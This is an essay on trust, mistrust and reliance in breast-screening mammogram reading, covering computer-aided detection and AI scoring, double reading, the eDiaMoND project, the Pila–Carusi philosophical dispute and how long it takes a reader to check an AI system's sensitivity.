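# Trust and mistrust in automated and distributed expert systems: the case of reading mammograms

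## Trust, reliance and the reading of screening mammograms

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have their breasts X-rayed every one to three years. Radiologists or specially trained radiographers, usually called readers, then decide from the images, called mammograms, which women should come back for tests. In most European programmes a second reader also judges every mammogram, and since 1998 hospitals have been able to buy software that marks suspicious areas on the image. A reader must therefore decide, many times a day, how much weight to give a colleague's judgement or the software's output, neither of which she can fully check.

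Suppose a woman has cancer, but the reader looking through her mammogram finds nothing that warrants calling her back. The reader then switches on the software. No marks appear, so the reader passes the case as normal.

*Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, reports a comparison which suggests that when the software fails to mark a cancer, readers might miss it even if they would have caught it without the software. Two similar groups of readers judged the same mammograms, one group with the software and the other without. Among the cancers that the software had not marked, readers without it recalled 54% and readers with it only 33%. The researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the software misses, so the gap is not an estimate for ordinary clinics.

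### The reading task

A radiographer takes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. Two views are needed because a mammogram flattens the breast into a single plane, where overlapping tissue can hide a tumour or look like one. The reader looks for masses, tissue pulled out of shape without a visible mass, dense areas in one breast with no counterpart in the other, and clusters of tiny bright calcium deposits. She also compares the images with any earlier mammograms, since a finding that has not changed over the years is less worrying.

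The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further imaging at a hospital and, if the abnormality is still there, a biopsy. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, describes this decision with signal detection theory, a statistical framework from psychology. Each examination leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion, and she recalls the woman if it passes a threshold. Women with cancer tend to arouse more suspicion than women without it, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for tests. An aid can therefore change a reader's results either by helping her tell the groups apart or by shifting her threshold, and only the first is a gain in skill.

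Most European programmes add a second reading because two people will not always miss the same thing. In the Netherlands, two radiologists judge each examination independently. If they disagree about recall, one of them looks again, and either the woman goes for tests or a third radiologist makes the final decision. Other countries send disagreements to an arbitrator or a consensus meeting. In the United States, a single reader usually decides, and about 10% of women are recalled, compared with 2.3% in the Netherlands. Gommers attributes this difference partly to fear of lawsuits over missed cancers.

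Earlier studies found that double reading detects more cancers than single reading. The gain seems to depend on which readers are paired. In a laboratory study of 12 radiologists that Gommers describes, the best sets of pairs did better than single readers, while the worst showed no significant gain in sensitivity. She then used some 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway to look for a pairing rule that screening programmes could use. Pairing readers with similar or opposite rates of recall and cancer detection did no better than pairing them at random.

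European guidelines recommend that the second reader should not see the first reader's decision, but in the English data from 2012 to 2014, the second reader at most centres could see it. A second reader who opens a mammogram knowing that a colleague has passed it as normal is in much the same position as a reader looking at an image without marks.

### How rare cancer is, and how programmes count errors

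According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the English programme found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened. A reader so sees more than a hundred normal examinations for each cancer the programme finds. Most recalls are also false alarms. In the previous year, 68,664 women went for further checks, and 16,677 of them, about one in four, had cancer (NHS England, 2025).

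The table below gives Dutch screening results for 2021 per 10,000 women. They come from *Monitor Dutch breast cancer screening programme 2024* (2025), an annual report by RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. 2021 is the latest year for which the report includes interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors find after a negative screen and before the next screen is due.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All women |
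|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 83 | 173 | 256 |
| Not recalled | 27 (interval cancers) | 9,717 | 9,744 |
| All women | 110 | 9,890 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, which is 83 of 110, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, which is 9,717 of 9,890, or a little over 98%. RIVM reports 98.7%, slightly higher than its own counts give, and cautions that outcome data since 2020 are incomplete. The figures are similar in Sweden, where *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5% for ordinary double reading.

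Only some of the 27 interval cancers can be attributed to the readers, because some tumours grow between screens and others do not show on the X-ray. In the studies that Gommers reviews, experts who re-examined the earlier images judged that between 14% and 35% of interval cancers had been missed, which would be four to nine of the 27. The range is wide because experts can disagree, in hindsight, about whether a tumour was visible.

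The rarity of cancer also makes it hard to learn whom or what to trust. A program that never marked anything would be right about 9,890 of these 10,000 women but would miss every cancer. Two readers who agree that a case is normal are nearly always right, so their agreement is little evidence of how well either would detect a cancer. When they are wrong, they may not find out for two years, if at all.

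### Colleagues, distant colleagues and software

A screening programme is a distributed expert system. Several people and machines help judge each case, often from different places, and none of them has all the evidence. The radiographer meets the woman, while the readers typically work through a batch of images a day or two later. Dutch radiographers can flag a finding when they take the image. If the radiologist then decides against recall, a pop-up appears, and the radiologist can dismiss it or change the decision. The hospital that does the biopsy learns whether a woman has cancer, but only for the women the readers referred.

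A reader may share the judgement with a colleague in the same room. She can ask what he saw and have him point to it, and over the years she gets to know his habits and his record, which the literature calls biographical familiarity. The colleague may instead work at another site, since digital images make it easy to pair readers who have never met. She may then receive little more than his decision and a category on a standard scale. Programmes commonly keep figures on each reader's recalls and detected cancers, but she may never have looked at his.

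In the third arrangement, the reader works with software. She cannot question it as she would a colleague in the room, but its makers can test it on thousands of cases with known outcomes. Alberdi and colleagues treat the reader and the tool as one system and point out that the average accuracy of each is a poor guide to their combined accuracy. That depends more on how often the tool fails on the cases the reader would get wrong alone, and on whether its failures make her own decisions worse. The same reasoning applies to a second human reader.

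Computer-aided detection (CAD), the older kind of software, searches for features that its designers defined in advance and places marks, called prompts, on the image. Typically, the reader judges the mammogram first, then uses the prompts to check whether she has overlooked anything and revises her decision if necessary. The designers meant prompts to draw her attention and left her to decide what a marked area was. They also accepted many false prompts in order to miss few cancers. One study of a leading product counted an average of 2.06 prompts per case.

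Current AI systems learn patterns from large collections of mammograms. They still mark areas, but they also score each area and the examination as a whole, on most systems from 1 to 100. Some systems turn the overall score into a category such as low, intermediate or elevated. Programmes can also use AI for triage, sorting examinations before anyone reads them. In the Swedish trial by Gommers and colleagues, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read an examination and helped them detect suspicious areas.

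This changes what a reader can reasonably infer when the machine finds nothing. The absence of a CAD prompt was never meant as evidence of health, and the device's labelling warned users not to dismiss a finding because the tool had failed to mark it. A low AI score, however, assesses the whole examination, and a reader who gives it some weight is using the system as its makers intended. Results from experiments with CAD therefore need some care when applied to AI.

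### Trust, reliance and mistrust

Trust here means the attitude of expecting another person or a machine to do a task well, when one could be harmed if they don't. In screening, most of the harm falls on the woman being screened, but the reader of the mammogram is also exposed through being responsible for the decision. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the other person or the machine has produced.

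Trust and reliance often go together, but they don't have to. A radiologist who reads alone because a triage system sent her a low-risk case relies on that system even if she distrusts it. Another may trust her colleague completely and still search every image from scratch because the rules require it. So the 33% and 54% in the opening example are evidence about the readers' behaviour, but they don't establish what the readers thought of the software. Hoffman, Lee and colleagues (2009) add in *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* that people tend to keep their reliance at a fixed level while their trust rises or falls, until trust crosses some threshold and their behaviour changes abruptly. Sometimes a person can see how well a machine performs only while relying on it, so a reader who has given up on a tool may never find out that it has improved.

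Over-reliance means following output that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting output that one should have followed. If the reader in the opening example noticed a faint abnormality but dismissed it because no prompt appeared, she over-relied on the software. If she never saw the abnormality and would also have missed it without the software, it was an ordinary miss. The outcome for the woman screened is the same in both cases, so researchers need comparisons with unaided reading to tell them apart.

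Mistrust is a positive doubt that a system will do its task well, not just a lack of trust. A reader on her first day with a new system may have no view of it, and so neither trust nor mistrust it. Hoffman and colleagues mention a study that asked expert weather forecasters whether they trusted their technology, and many immediately answered "Never!" These forecasters expected it to fail and to need workarounds. But people who work around a system are still using it, so they can rely on a system they mistrust.

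Trust and mistrust can each be justified or unjustified, which gives four combinations. Hoffman and colleagues described these for automation in general, and each has a counterpart in mammogram reading.

A reader might know that her CAD tool has prompted up to 90% of cancers in tests. When it prompts an area that she had skimmed, she goes back to look at it properly, and her trust in the tool is justified. Later she finds a slight distortion that she cannot classify, and she lets it go because the tool has not prompted it. Her trust is now unjustified, even though she is right about the 90%. She is relying on the tool where it is weakest, because that figure is an average over all cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues found that the tool they studied tended to miss the same cancers that readers found difficult.

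Mistrust can also be justified or unjustified. Almost every prompt is false, since there are about two per case and only about one woman in a hundred has cancer, so a reader has good grounds to doubt each prompt until she has examined the spot. Her mistrust becomes unjustified if she gets so tired of false prompts that she stops looking at prompts at all, and one of them marks a tumour. Readers can also mistrust each other without good grounds. A reader may discount recalls from another site because she does not know who made them, although the programme's figures show that the readers there find as many cancers as her own colleagues do.

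In these examples, a reader both trusts and mistrusts the same tool, with good reason, because she expects different things of it. Hoffman and colleagues argue that trust is more often an estimate of which tasks one can leave to a person or machine than a single verdict on them. They also think that novices sometimes take computers to be infallible, while experienced practitioners become jaded and often trust them too little. In their view, both errors arise when workers cannot see what governs a machine's behaviour. They propose calibrated trust, which matches the machine's actual reliability. Their essay draws on earlier research and does not test these ideas on readers of medical images, so its claim about novices and experts is best treated as a hypothesis here.

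Trust in a tool that prompts nine cancers in ten can be justified and still end in a missed cancer. The scheme also does not settle what justifies trust. In the CAD examples, the justification depends on published figures about a product, but a radiologist who accepts the opinion of a colleague she has worked beside for twenty years has probably never looked up his sensitivity, and it is not obvious that she should.

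## The dispute over whether radiologists' trust needs reasons

Between 2005 and 2009, researchers argued over whether working beside a colleague for twenty years gives a mammogram reader a reason to trust his readings. The argument arose from a British project that tried to let hospitals read each other's mammograms. The fieldworkers who observed readers for the project thought any such system should fit the ways readers come to trust one another. A legal scholar objected that familiarity with a colleague is not a sound reason to trust him. A philosopher replied that without something like that familiarity, readers would have no reasons to think about at all.

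### A plan to share mammograms between sites

The eDiaMoND project had two years and a budget of £4.1 million. Partners at 12 sites set out to build a shared database of digitised mammograms and patient information, with four breast screening units as pilots (Hartswood, Jirotka and colleagues, 2005, *Working IT out in e-Science*). The database was to run on the Grid, a then-unfinished set of standards for linking computers and data across institutions. The partners hoped that this one database would serve screening, radiologist training and breast cancer research.

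Digital images were attractive for screening because they allowed distributed reading. Mammograms at the time were sheets of film, which are awkward to move. Readers were scarce, and a digital image could go to any unit that had a reader free.

To find out what readers would need from such a system, researchers took notes and filmed staff at routine work in screening units. They also brought clinicians into design meetings and watched them try out prototype workstations. Social scientists call this kind of close observation ethnography.

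Earlier fieldwork had shown that readers use the paper form on which they record their decisions to tell each other much more than whether to recall the woman. Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2002) studied the notes that readers in British screening centres added to this form. On one form, the radiographer had written that the woman had been on hormone replacement therapy (HRT) for two years and had a pain in her left breast, which her doctor thought was muscular. The first reader circled a spot on the printed outline of the breast and wrote "new". The second reader wrote "BT I think HRT related", meaning she thought the area was ordinary breast tissue that had changed with the hormones. On another form, a first reader had put a question mark beside "BT", which showed the next reader where he had been unsure.

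Jirotka, Procter and colleagues (2005), in *Collaboration and Trust in Healthcare Innovation*, concluded from the eDiaMoND fieldwork that trust among readers depends on the visibility of their work and on accountability for it. Roughly, colleagues can see what a reader did with a case, and they know whom to ask about it. By working together under these conditions, readers build up the biographical familiarity over which the later dispute arose. (Readers can get to know a machine's habits too, and Slack, Procter and colleagues, in *Suspicious Minds*, link trust in a prompting tool to how well its users can make sense of its behaviour.)

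The fieldwork also gave reason to doubt that the form would mean the same thing elsewhere. It looks standard, but the readers in each unit fill it in and interpret it in their own ways. Suppose one reader queries half of what he sees and another queries almost nothing. A question mark from the second deserves more attention, but a reader at a distant site cannot tell which of them wrote it.

Jirotka and colleagues therefore wanted future systems to be compatible with the ways clinicians already achieve trust. They said the same about ethics, where much depended on ordinary arrangements, such as tracking sheets that recorded where information had been and open-plan offices where nobody could easily look at a record unobserved. A system that delivered only an image and a colleague's decision would not have been compatible with these practices. Marks on paper are not guaranteed today either.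 Under the British government's guidance on image reading, *Breast screening*, readers are to record their findings in the national software as they go, and whether they also annotate any paperwork depends on local protocols.

Fieldwork of this kind can show how readers form opinions of each other, but checking whether those opinions are correct would require comparing them with each colleague's recalls and missed cancers. eDiaMoND also did not properly test distributed reading. Ethical approval took about eighteen months of the project's two years, and Hartswood and colleagues recount that the technical partners narrowed their attention to a few computing problems that mattered less and less to the clinicians. The fieldworkers' claims about trust between distant readers were predictions based on how readers worked side by side.

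### Pila's objection

Justine Pila (2009), in *Authorship and e-science*, drew a different conclusion from the same fieldwork. She accepted that scientists and doctors must trust one another, for practical and moral reasons. But scientific rigour also needs scepticism, and she proposed that the conventions of authorship, which determine whose name goes on a piece of work, could preserve it among people who mostly trust each other.

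Pila regarded mammograms and diagnostic reports as works with authors, and in law they are subject to copyright. An unsigned report of "normal" is easy to take as a fact about the woman. A signature marks it as one reader's opinion, and a colleague can then ask whether that reader usually gets such cases right. Pila thought that different interests might call for attribution to an employer, a supervisor or a pseudonym instead. A screening service could, for instance, give each reader a code, so that colleagues at other sites could follow a reader's record without knowing who he was.

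Biographical familiarity does poorly by this standard. Annamaria Carusi, the philosopher who replied to Pila, summarises the objection that familiarity is not a sound reason for trust or mistrust because it seems to remove the possibility of mistrust. The objection is understandable, since two readers who share an office for twenty years become familiar with each other whether or not either is good at the job. Nobody could tell from their familiarity alone whether either deserves trust.

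The objection is correct about the years of acquaintance, but the fieldworkers also reported that readers learn each other's weaknesses as well as strengths. A reader who has noticed that her colleague tends to pass faint distortions has learned to mistrust him on them, and she can say so and check it against the cases. Familiarity of this sort can lead to mistrust as well as trust, so the objection works only against someone who offers the acquaintance itself as the reason for trusting.

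A more modest worry, and one harder to dismiss, is that knowing who made a judgement may dull the doubts a reader would otherwise have had. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a retrospective study, found that second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader who was more experienced than they were, and less likely to agree when they had more experience themselves. The researchers concluded that the first reader's opinion influences the second's. However, experienced first readers may also make fewer odd decisions, which could explain part of the pattern. Rates of agreement had no significant association with cancer detection or recall, although cancers are rare enough that the study could have missed a small effect. Seniority is also only one of the things a reader knows about a colleague. The study therefore makes deference plausible but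 does not show that it did harm or that familiarity caused it.

Authorship is harder to rely on when readers work at a distance. Pila compared the breast units with CalFlora, a Californian service that publishes plant observations by amateurs and professionals. Professionals who know one another can often judge a report by the observer's name, because they know who is reliable. CalFlora's contributors and users were often strangers, so it had to find other ways of judging reports. Pila criticised the eDiaMoND researchers for drawing on a study of CalFlora without noticing how different the two settings were.

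Distributed reading, however, would make the breast units more like CalFlora, because the second reader might never have worked with the first, who could be in another city. She can learn from his signature whose judgement she has in front of her and whom to hold responsible. To decide how far to trust that judgement, she needs either to have worked with him or to see public figures on his past readings.

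### Carusi's reply

Carusi replied in the same issue of the journal *Social Epistemology*. She thought the disagreement came down to what it means to have a reason for trusting someone and to reflect on that reason. Her own proposal rests on implicit trust, which she describes in two forms. People may trust before they have any reasons, or their trust may be contained in reasons about something else. For example, a reader might say, "Recall her, because this cluster was not there three years ago." The reader's reason is about the breast, but it contains trust in whoever took the earlier mammogram and filed it under the right name.

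Carusi combined this with the idea of a space of reasons, a phrase that philosophers took from Wilfrid Sellars. Something can be a reason only among people who share norms about what counts as one. Written out as premises, her argument against Pila goes roughly like this:

1. A reader should trust or mistrust a colleague's reading on the basis of reasons that she can reflect on.
2. Something counts as a reason for accepting or rejecting a reading only where readers share norms about what makes a reading acceptable.
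3. Readers establish these norms by working together, which they can do only if they already trust one another without having reasons for it.
4. This prior trust is part of biographical familiarity, so a reader who may not draw on biographical familiarity must do without it.
5. Therefore, a reader who has to give reasons but may not draw on biographical familiarity has no reasons to reflect on.

Premise 1's demand for reasons comes from Pila, and Carusi aims to show that it defeats itself if one also rules out biographical familiarity. She does not object to reflection itself. Van Baalen and Carusi (2017), in *Implicit trust in clinical decision-making by multidisciplinary teams*, agree that trust in a clinical team should be reflective and based on reasons. Some philosophers would reject even that, holding that a person may believe what others tell her unless she has evidence against it.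 Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, is among those who have recently returned to the idea of unquestioned trust. Premise 1 is reasonable in breast screening, where believing by default would be risky because the evidence against a wrong "normal" may take years to arrive.

Premise 2 is also hard to deny. A cluster of tiny calcium deposits is a reason for recall only to people who know what such clusters can mean. But training and textbooks spread many of these norms across the whole profession, so two readers who have never met will both accept that a biopsy is stronger evidence than an opinion about a shadow. Carusi's argument requires some norms to develop locally, among people who work together. There is evidence that some do. The readers' ways of annotating forms differed between units, and a lung specialist told van Baalen and Carusi in an interview that even if a paper proved a new scanning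 method in a hundred patients, he would want to see it work with his own unit's patients, scanner and staff.

Carusi and Pila disagreed about whether mammogram readers have to trust one another before they have reasons to, and about how to interpret an example from the historian Steven Shapin. When Shapin extracted DNA in a genetics laboratory, he had to take countless small things on trust, down to the labels on the bottles. He could have doubted any one of them, but to test it he would have had to trust something else. Carusi took this as a description of how trust works and thought Pila had misread it as advice on how to trust better.

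The example shows that every check relies on something unchecked, but not that a reader must always leave any particular colleague unchecked. She can test one colleague's readings while relying on the pathologist, and later test the pathologist's reports while relying on someone else. Learning to read mammograms perhaps supports Carusi better. A trainee has to accept her teacher's word that a certain shadow is harmless, since she cannot yet judge shadows. Once she can, she can compare what he taught her with the biopsy results. Premise 3 is therefore true of beginners, and of some trust at every moment. Pila could concede this and still demand that readers examine their trust in one another.

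Premise 4 is the part of the argument most open to objection. A reader acquires trust and shared norms in her training and keeps them when she moves to a unit where she knows nobody. A stranger who trained in the same way has most of them too. Readers at different sites might also develop common norms by discussing cases over a video link. If prior trust has sources other than long acquaintance, readers who are forbidden to rely on acquaintance can still draw on those other sources. Pila's side can add that a distant reader's figures for recalls and detected cancers are a reason to trust him that one can reflect on without having met him.

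Such figures take a long time to accumulate, however, which partly supports Carusi's position. At the English rate of nine cancers found per 1,000 women, a reader who examines 5,000 mammograms in a year will see about 45 of these cancers. If one reader catches 75% of them and another 85%, they differ by four or five cases, a gap that chance could easily produce. The figures also don't show why the distant reader passed this woman's mammogram. A colleague who knows his work might be able to guess. Carusi makes a similar point about literature, an analogy that she thinks works both ways. Critics commonly use an author's other books to interpret the one they are reading, and to do that they must have read the other books themselves.

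Her argument still supports a weaker conclusion than hers. If a programme pairs strangers and gives them no common training, discussion of cases or feedback, they will have very little basis for trust or mistrust. The programme could provide these things even to readers who are not long-time colleagues.

### How one hospital team came to trust its images

The 2009 argument about how trust must work relied on other people's fieldwork. Van Baalen and Carusi later did their own fieldwork on a different disease, with a team at one of eight centres in the UK and Ireland that diagnose and treat pulmonary hypertension. In this life-threatening condition, high pressure in the artery from the heart to the lungs strains the right side of the heart. They observed the team's weekly meetings, interviewed eleven people and filmed two radiologists reporting a scan together.

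The team is also a distributed expert system. The lung specialists take the history and examine the patient, the radiographers produce the images, and the radiologists interpret them. At the weekly imaging meeting, a specialist presents the patient and says what he wants to know. The radiologist shows the scans, compares them with earlier ones and sometimes asks for more of the history. Once they agree, the specialist says the conclusion aloud as he writes it in the record. He also mentions the results of the standard test for the disease, which measures pressures in the heart with a catheter, so that the radiologists gradually learn how their images correspond to those pressures.

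After years of this, each group had changed how the other worked. One specialist said he could look at an image and know what the radiologists would report. The radiologists had learned which features mattered to the specialists. Van Baalen and Carusi argue that the specialists' confidence is based on more than how often the radiologists had been right, because the two groups had come to pick out the same things in a scan.

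They distinguish two forms of implicit trust in the team. Trust A is trust that a person gives without first reflecting on reasons, whether or not there are any. For instance, the team members took it for granted that their colleagues were conscientious and put patients first. In Trust B, people do reflect on reasons, but the reasons are directly about the task and only indirectly about the colleague. The team develops these reasons only while doing the task together.

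Their example of Trust B is the outline of the right ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the lungs. The scanner produces a stack of image slices through the beating heart. A radiographer traces the edge of the chamber on every slice, once for the moment just before it contracts and once for the moment just after. Software then works out the two volumes and the ejection fraction, the share of the blood that the chamber pumps out with each beat:

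ejection fraction = (volume before − volume after) ÷ volume before

In an invented example, if the heart chamber holds 150 ml before it contracts and 90 ml after, the ejection fraction is 60 ÷ 150, or 40%. If the radiographer traces the second outline slightly too large and the software calculates 110 ml instead, the result drops to 27%. The doctors use the ejection fraction to judge how severe the disease is, so their judgment depends a good deal on where someone decides the heart wall begins.

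The radiologists receive the numbers in a report and have to trust the tracing behind them. Radiographers, radiologists and engineers had worked out together, over many rounds, how to draw the outline, which gave them grounds for questioning a result that looked wrong. One doctor described a ventricle that looked normal on the scan but came with a very low ejection fraction. "It can't be true," he said, attributing it to technical difficulties. As he reflected on whether the image and the number agreed, he was also judging, without saying so, whether to trust the work of the person who had traced the outline.

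This is a believable account of how specialists can assess work they could not do themselves, and it partly answers Pila. The team had reasons for mistrusting some readings. Its members would take a general radiologist's report back to their own radiologist, who sometimes told them it was "rubbish". But in these two cases the doubt was about an outsider and a technical process. The doctor who disbelieved the ejection fraction blamed the technology, although a colleague had drawn the line by hand. Two remarks are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect if Pila were right that familiarity with people makes it hard to doubt them.

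The interviews support the theory less well than van Baalen and Carusi suggest. Van Baalen and Carusi were struck that people answered questions about trust by talking about evidence, and they infer that the team attends to the task and only indirectly to its members. But clinicians may also have talked about evidence because they preferred not to appraise their colleagues in front of a researcher. And when the doctor in the ejection fraction example was asked what makes him trust some people more, he first mentioned their long record of correct diagnoses, which is a reason about the people themselves.

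The team's members met face to face every week and had different skills, whereas two screening readers have the same skill and may never speak. Unlike a screening programme, the team also had catheter measurements from its patients, against which everybody could calibrate the images. Van Baalen and Carusi caution that this team worked unusually closely with imaging engineers and may not be typical. Their study shows how trust can grow where people share a task and talk about it, but it did not include readers who share only a computer system.

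### Whether a team can catch an error that it shares

If everyone in the hospital team had settled on the generous outline, ejection fractions would come out too low for every patient. Nobody would find a low figure odd, because they would all be used to low figures. A radiologist who checked the tracing against the agreed method would find that the radiographer had followed it. The team can catch one person's slip because they share a way of seeing, but for the same reason they would miss a mistake in the method itself.

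Van Baalen and Carusi acknowledge that people with authority can sway a group, and that those who disagree may keep quiet when a meeting is expected to end in consensus. They did not examine whether either happened in this team. They think the deeper difficulty is that it is hard to say from what standpoint anyone could evaluate a team's whole framework. Adopting a new technique can even destroy the means of comparing it with the old one. One radiologist told them that the team now did barely one of the older X-ray examinations of the lung arteries a year and was losing the skill to interpret them.

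They answer that teams are open to outside influence. New members arrive with their own education, visitors sit in on meetings, hospitals have systems of oversight, and researchers in the team must satisfy peer reviewers. Trust within the team is part of a wider network of trust between institutions, and they think the network strengthens each relationship in it. They advise against demanding "independent" reasons as a remedy, because a team may be unable to apply such reasons meaningfully.

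Porosity probably helps, but their description of the team weakens the point. Existing members recruit new senior colleagues, often through people they already know, and senior members train the juniors. A newcomer who reads the scans differently is therefore under pressure to learn to see what the others see. Reviewers and visitors may also belong to the same specialty and share its habits.

The advice against independent reasons seems mistaken even for the heart team. A catheter can also estimate how much blood the heart pumps per minute, and that estimate does not depend on where anyone traces an outline. In the invented example, the correct outline gives 60 ml per beat and the generous one 40 ml. At 70 beats a minute, ignoring any leak through the valves, that is 4.2 litres a minute against 2.8. If the catheter kept showing about 4.2 litres in patients for whom the images gave 2.8, the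 team would have evidence against its own method. But if it dismissed each discrepancy as a technical fault, it could go on for a long time without noticing that the catheter figure was always higher.

In breast screening, a shared error leaves even less trace at the time. If two readers have both learned to disregard a certain kind of faint distortion, they will both call a mammogram with that distortion normal, and because they agree, the case never goes to a third reader. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends auditing cancers that only one of the two readers spotted and giving both readers the results. It calls these cases a useful exercise for all readers because the signs are often subtle. Such an audit can show what one reader tends to miss and the other catches, but it does not include cancers that both missed.

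That cancer may turn up later as an interval cancer. If experts then judge that the tumour was visible on the earlier images, as they do for many interval cancers, they have found an error that double reading failed to prevent. Van Baalen and Carusi could answer that a later diagnosis corrects the readers only because the readers already agree that a biopsy overrides an image, and that this agreement is part of their space of reasons. That seems true, but it means that a team's shared framework can include independent reasons, provided the team has accepted in advance that certain results will overrule it.

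A distant reader might be another safeguard because she has not picked up the unit's habits, which is what worried the eDiaMoND fieldworkers. She may notice what the unit's own readers have learned to ignore, though she would need enough training in common with them for her disagreement to be informative. Gommers's comparison of reader pairs does not settle whether this would work, because Gommers sorted readers by how often they recalled women and found cancers, and two readers can differ in both respects but still overlook the same things.

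## What could count as a good reason to trust a reading system

Suppose a breast unit installs an AI system that gives every mammogram a score from 1 to 100. A reader finds nothing suspicious in a woman's images, the system scores them 4, and the reader moves on with a little more confidence. If a colleague asked why the 4 should reassure her, she might answer that the system has usually been right, that she understands how it works, that an organization she respects has tested it, or that she has never had cause to doubt it.

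None of these answers depends on having worked with anyone, so Pila's objection to familiarity doesn't apply to them. But each has its own problems. Philosophers also developed most of the relevant arguments for cases where one person believes another, and some of those arguments fail when the other party is a machine.

### Whether trust needs evidence

In philosophy, testimony means anything one person tells another. David Hume thought we should believe testimony only as far as experience shows that such reports turn out to be true. This view is called reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to evidence from perception, memory and inference. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought people naturally and properly believe one another unless they have reason to doubt. Tyler Burge gave this anti-reductionist view its best-known modern form in 1993. He argued that a person may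 accept what others tell her without first collecting evidence about them, unless she has stronger reasons not to.

Reductionists worry that someone who believes by default will believe liars and fools until she catches them. Anti-reductionists reply that nobody could meet the reductionist's demand. A child cannot check her parents' word before she has learned a language from them, and adults have verified very few of the reports they depend on. Some reductionists, such as Elizabeth Fricker, therefore ask only for some evidence that the particular speaker is reliable on the subject, rather than proof that people in general are reliable.

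Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, similarly holds that trust between people should normally follow the evidence, but he also recognises a kind of trust that goes beyond it. If a friend says she is innocent despite strong evidence against her, you may still feel that you ought to trust her, partly because trusting someone shows respect. This also applies, less strongly, to colleagues. A reader who rechecks everything her partner has passed may offend him, which is some reason not to do it. Software can't be offended, so this reason for trusting beyond the evidence doesn't apply when the partner is a machine.

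Trusting people can also make them more reliable. Simpson points out that someone who accepts another's trust has a reason to live up to it, and that this reason can persist when circumstances change. A radiologist who knows that a colleague is counting on his opinion may take a second look at a difficult case, whereas an AI system computes the same score regardless of who relies on it.

The anti-reductionist default is also hard to apply to a machine. Burge's argument assumes that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, but no rational source has considered this woman's mammogram and judged it to be a 4. The makers assert something general, for instance that cancer is rare among women with low scores. If the default covers anything, it covers that claim, and the makers have a commercial interest in it. The reader therefore has reason to want evidence even if she would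 take a colleague's word.

### A record of past accuracy

The most obvious reason to trust a reading system is that it has been accurate before. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's results without being able to follow how it reached them. They say that if someone halted such an algorithm partway through, no human could account for its state or predict the next one. They think doctors should accept this limitation and look outside the algorithm for evidence that it is reliable.

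Their view, computational reliabilism, comes from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which compare its output with known solutions and with experimental data
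- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts.

Being right "most of the time" is too weak a standard for screening. Most women screened do not have cancer, so a program that never marked anything would meet it. A useful record has to give sensitivity and specificity separately, and sensitivity is hard to estimate for a single reader, who sees few women with cancer.

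A reader would learn only slowly from her own cases how well the machine detects cancer. In an invented example, she reads mammograms from 5,000 women a year and 6 in every 1,000 have cancer, which makes 30 cancers, fewer than an English reader would see. The makers claim that the machine has a sensitivity of 90%, but she suspects that it is only 80%. In one year, a 90% machine would miss about three of the 30 cancers and an 80% machine about six. But an 80% machine has about a one in eight chance of missing three or fewer.

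Suppose she wants a test that wrongly condemns a 90% machine at most 5% of the time and exposes an 80% machine at least 80% of the time. The standard approximation for the number of cancers she needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80% are 1.645 and 0.842. Of 69 cancers, the better machine would miss about seven and the worse one about 14. At 30 cancers a year, she would need more than two years to see 69.

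This test presumes that the makers are right until the misses show otherwise. If she instead presumed a sensitivity of 80% and looked for evidence of 90%, the same formula with the two figures swapped would require 83 cancers. Withholding trust until there is positive evidence therefore makes the test about half a year longer in this example.

She might see no misses in her first 30 cancers, which would be strong evidence that the machine catches more than 80% of cancers. But a machine that misses 9.5% of cancers would also miss none of 30 about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard she still couldn't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%.

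These calculations assume that she hears about every miss at once, but in practice she hears quickly only about cancers that the machine missed and somebody else caught. Suppose that she would find 24 of the 30 cancers alone and that the machine also flags 24, but four of the six it misses are cancers she misses too. It flags the other two that she missed, so she looks again and recalls both women. The unit has now found 26 cancers, of which the machine flagged 24, so its sensitivity looks to her like 92% when it is really 80%. The remaining four may surface a year or two later as interval cancers, perhaps at a hospital that never tells her. The more the machine's misses overlap with hers, the higher its sensitivity will appear to her.

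A record can also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that has learned to expect serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. After the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm still overestimates how serious those patients' cancers are. They also note that many algorithms change as they receive new information. A reader who needs more than two years to collect 69 cancers may have to start counting again because the makers have replaced the software in the meantime.

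Véliz and colleagues also raise the problem of overtreatment, which they think only randomised trials can reveal. If doctors remove a tumour that would never have harmed the patient, nothing that happens afterwards shows that the operation was unnecessary. A screening record would count the tumour as a success for the machine that found it. This seriously limits what track records can show, because part of a more sensitive machine's advantage could come from finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

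Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, answer that their list of indicators was not meant to be complete and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. One could add, for example, a measure of the system's uncertainty about each result. This seems the right reply, though it makes the theory less definite. A programme can treat an old record as weak evidence about a new version, but the theory gives no rule for how weak.

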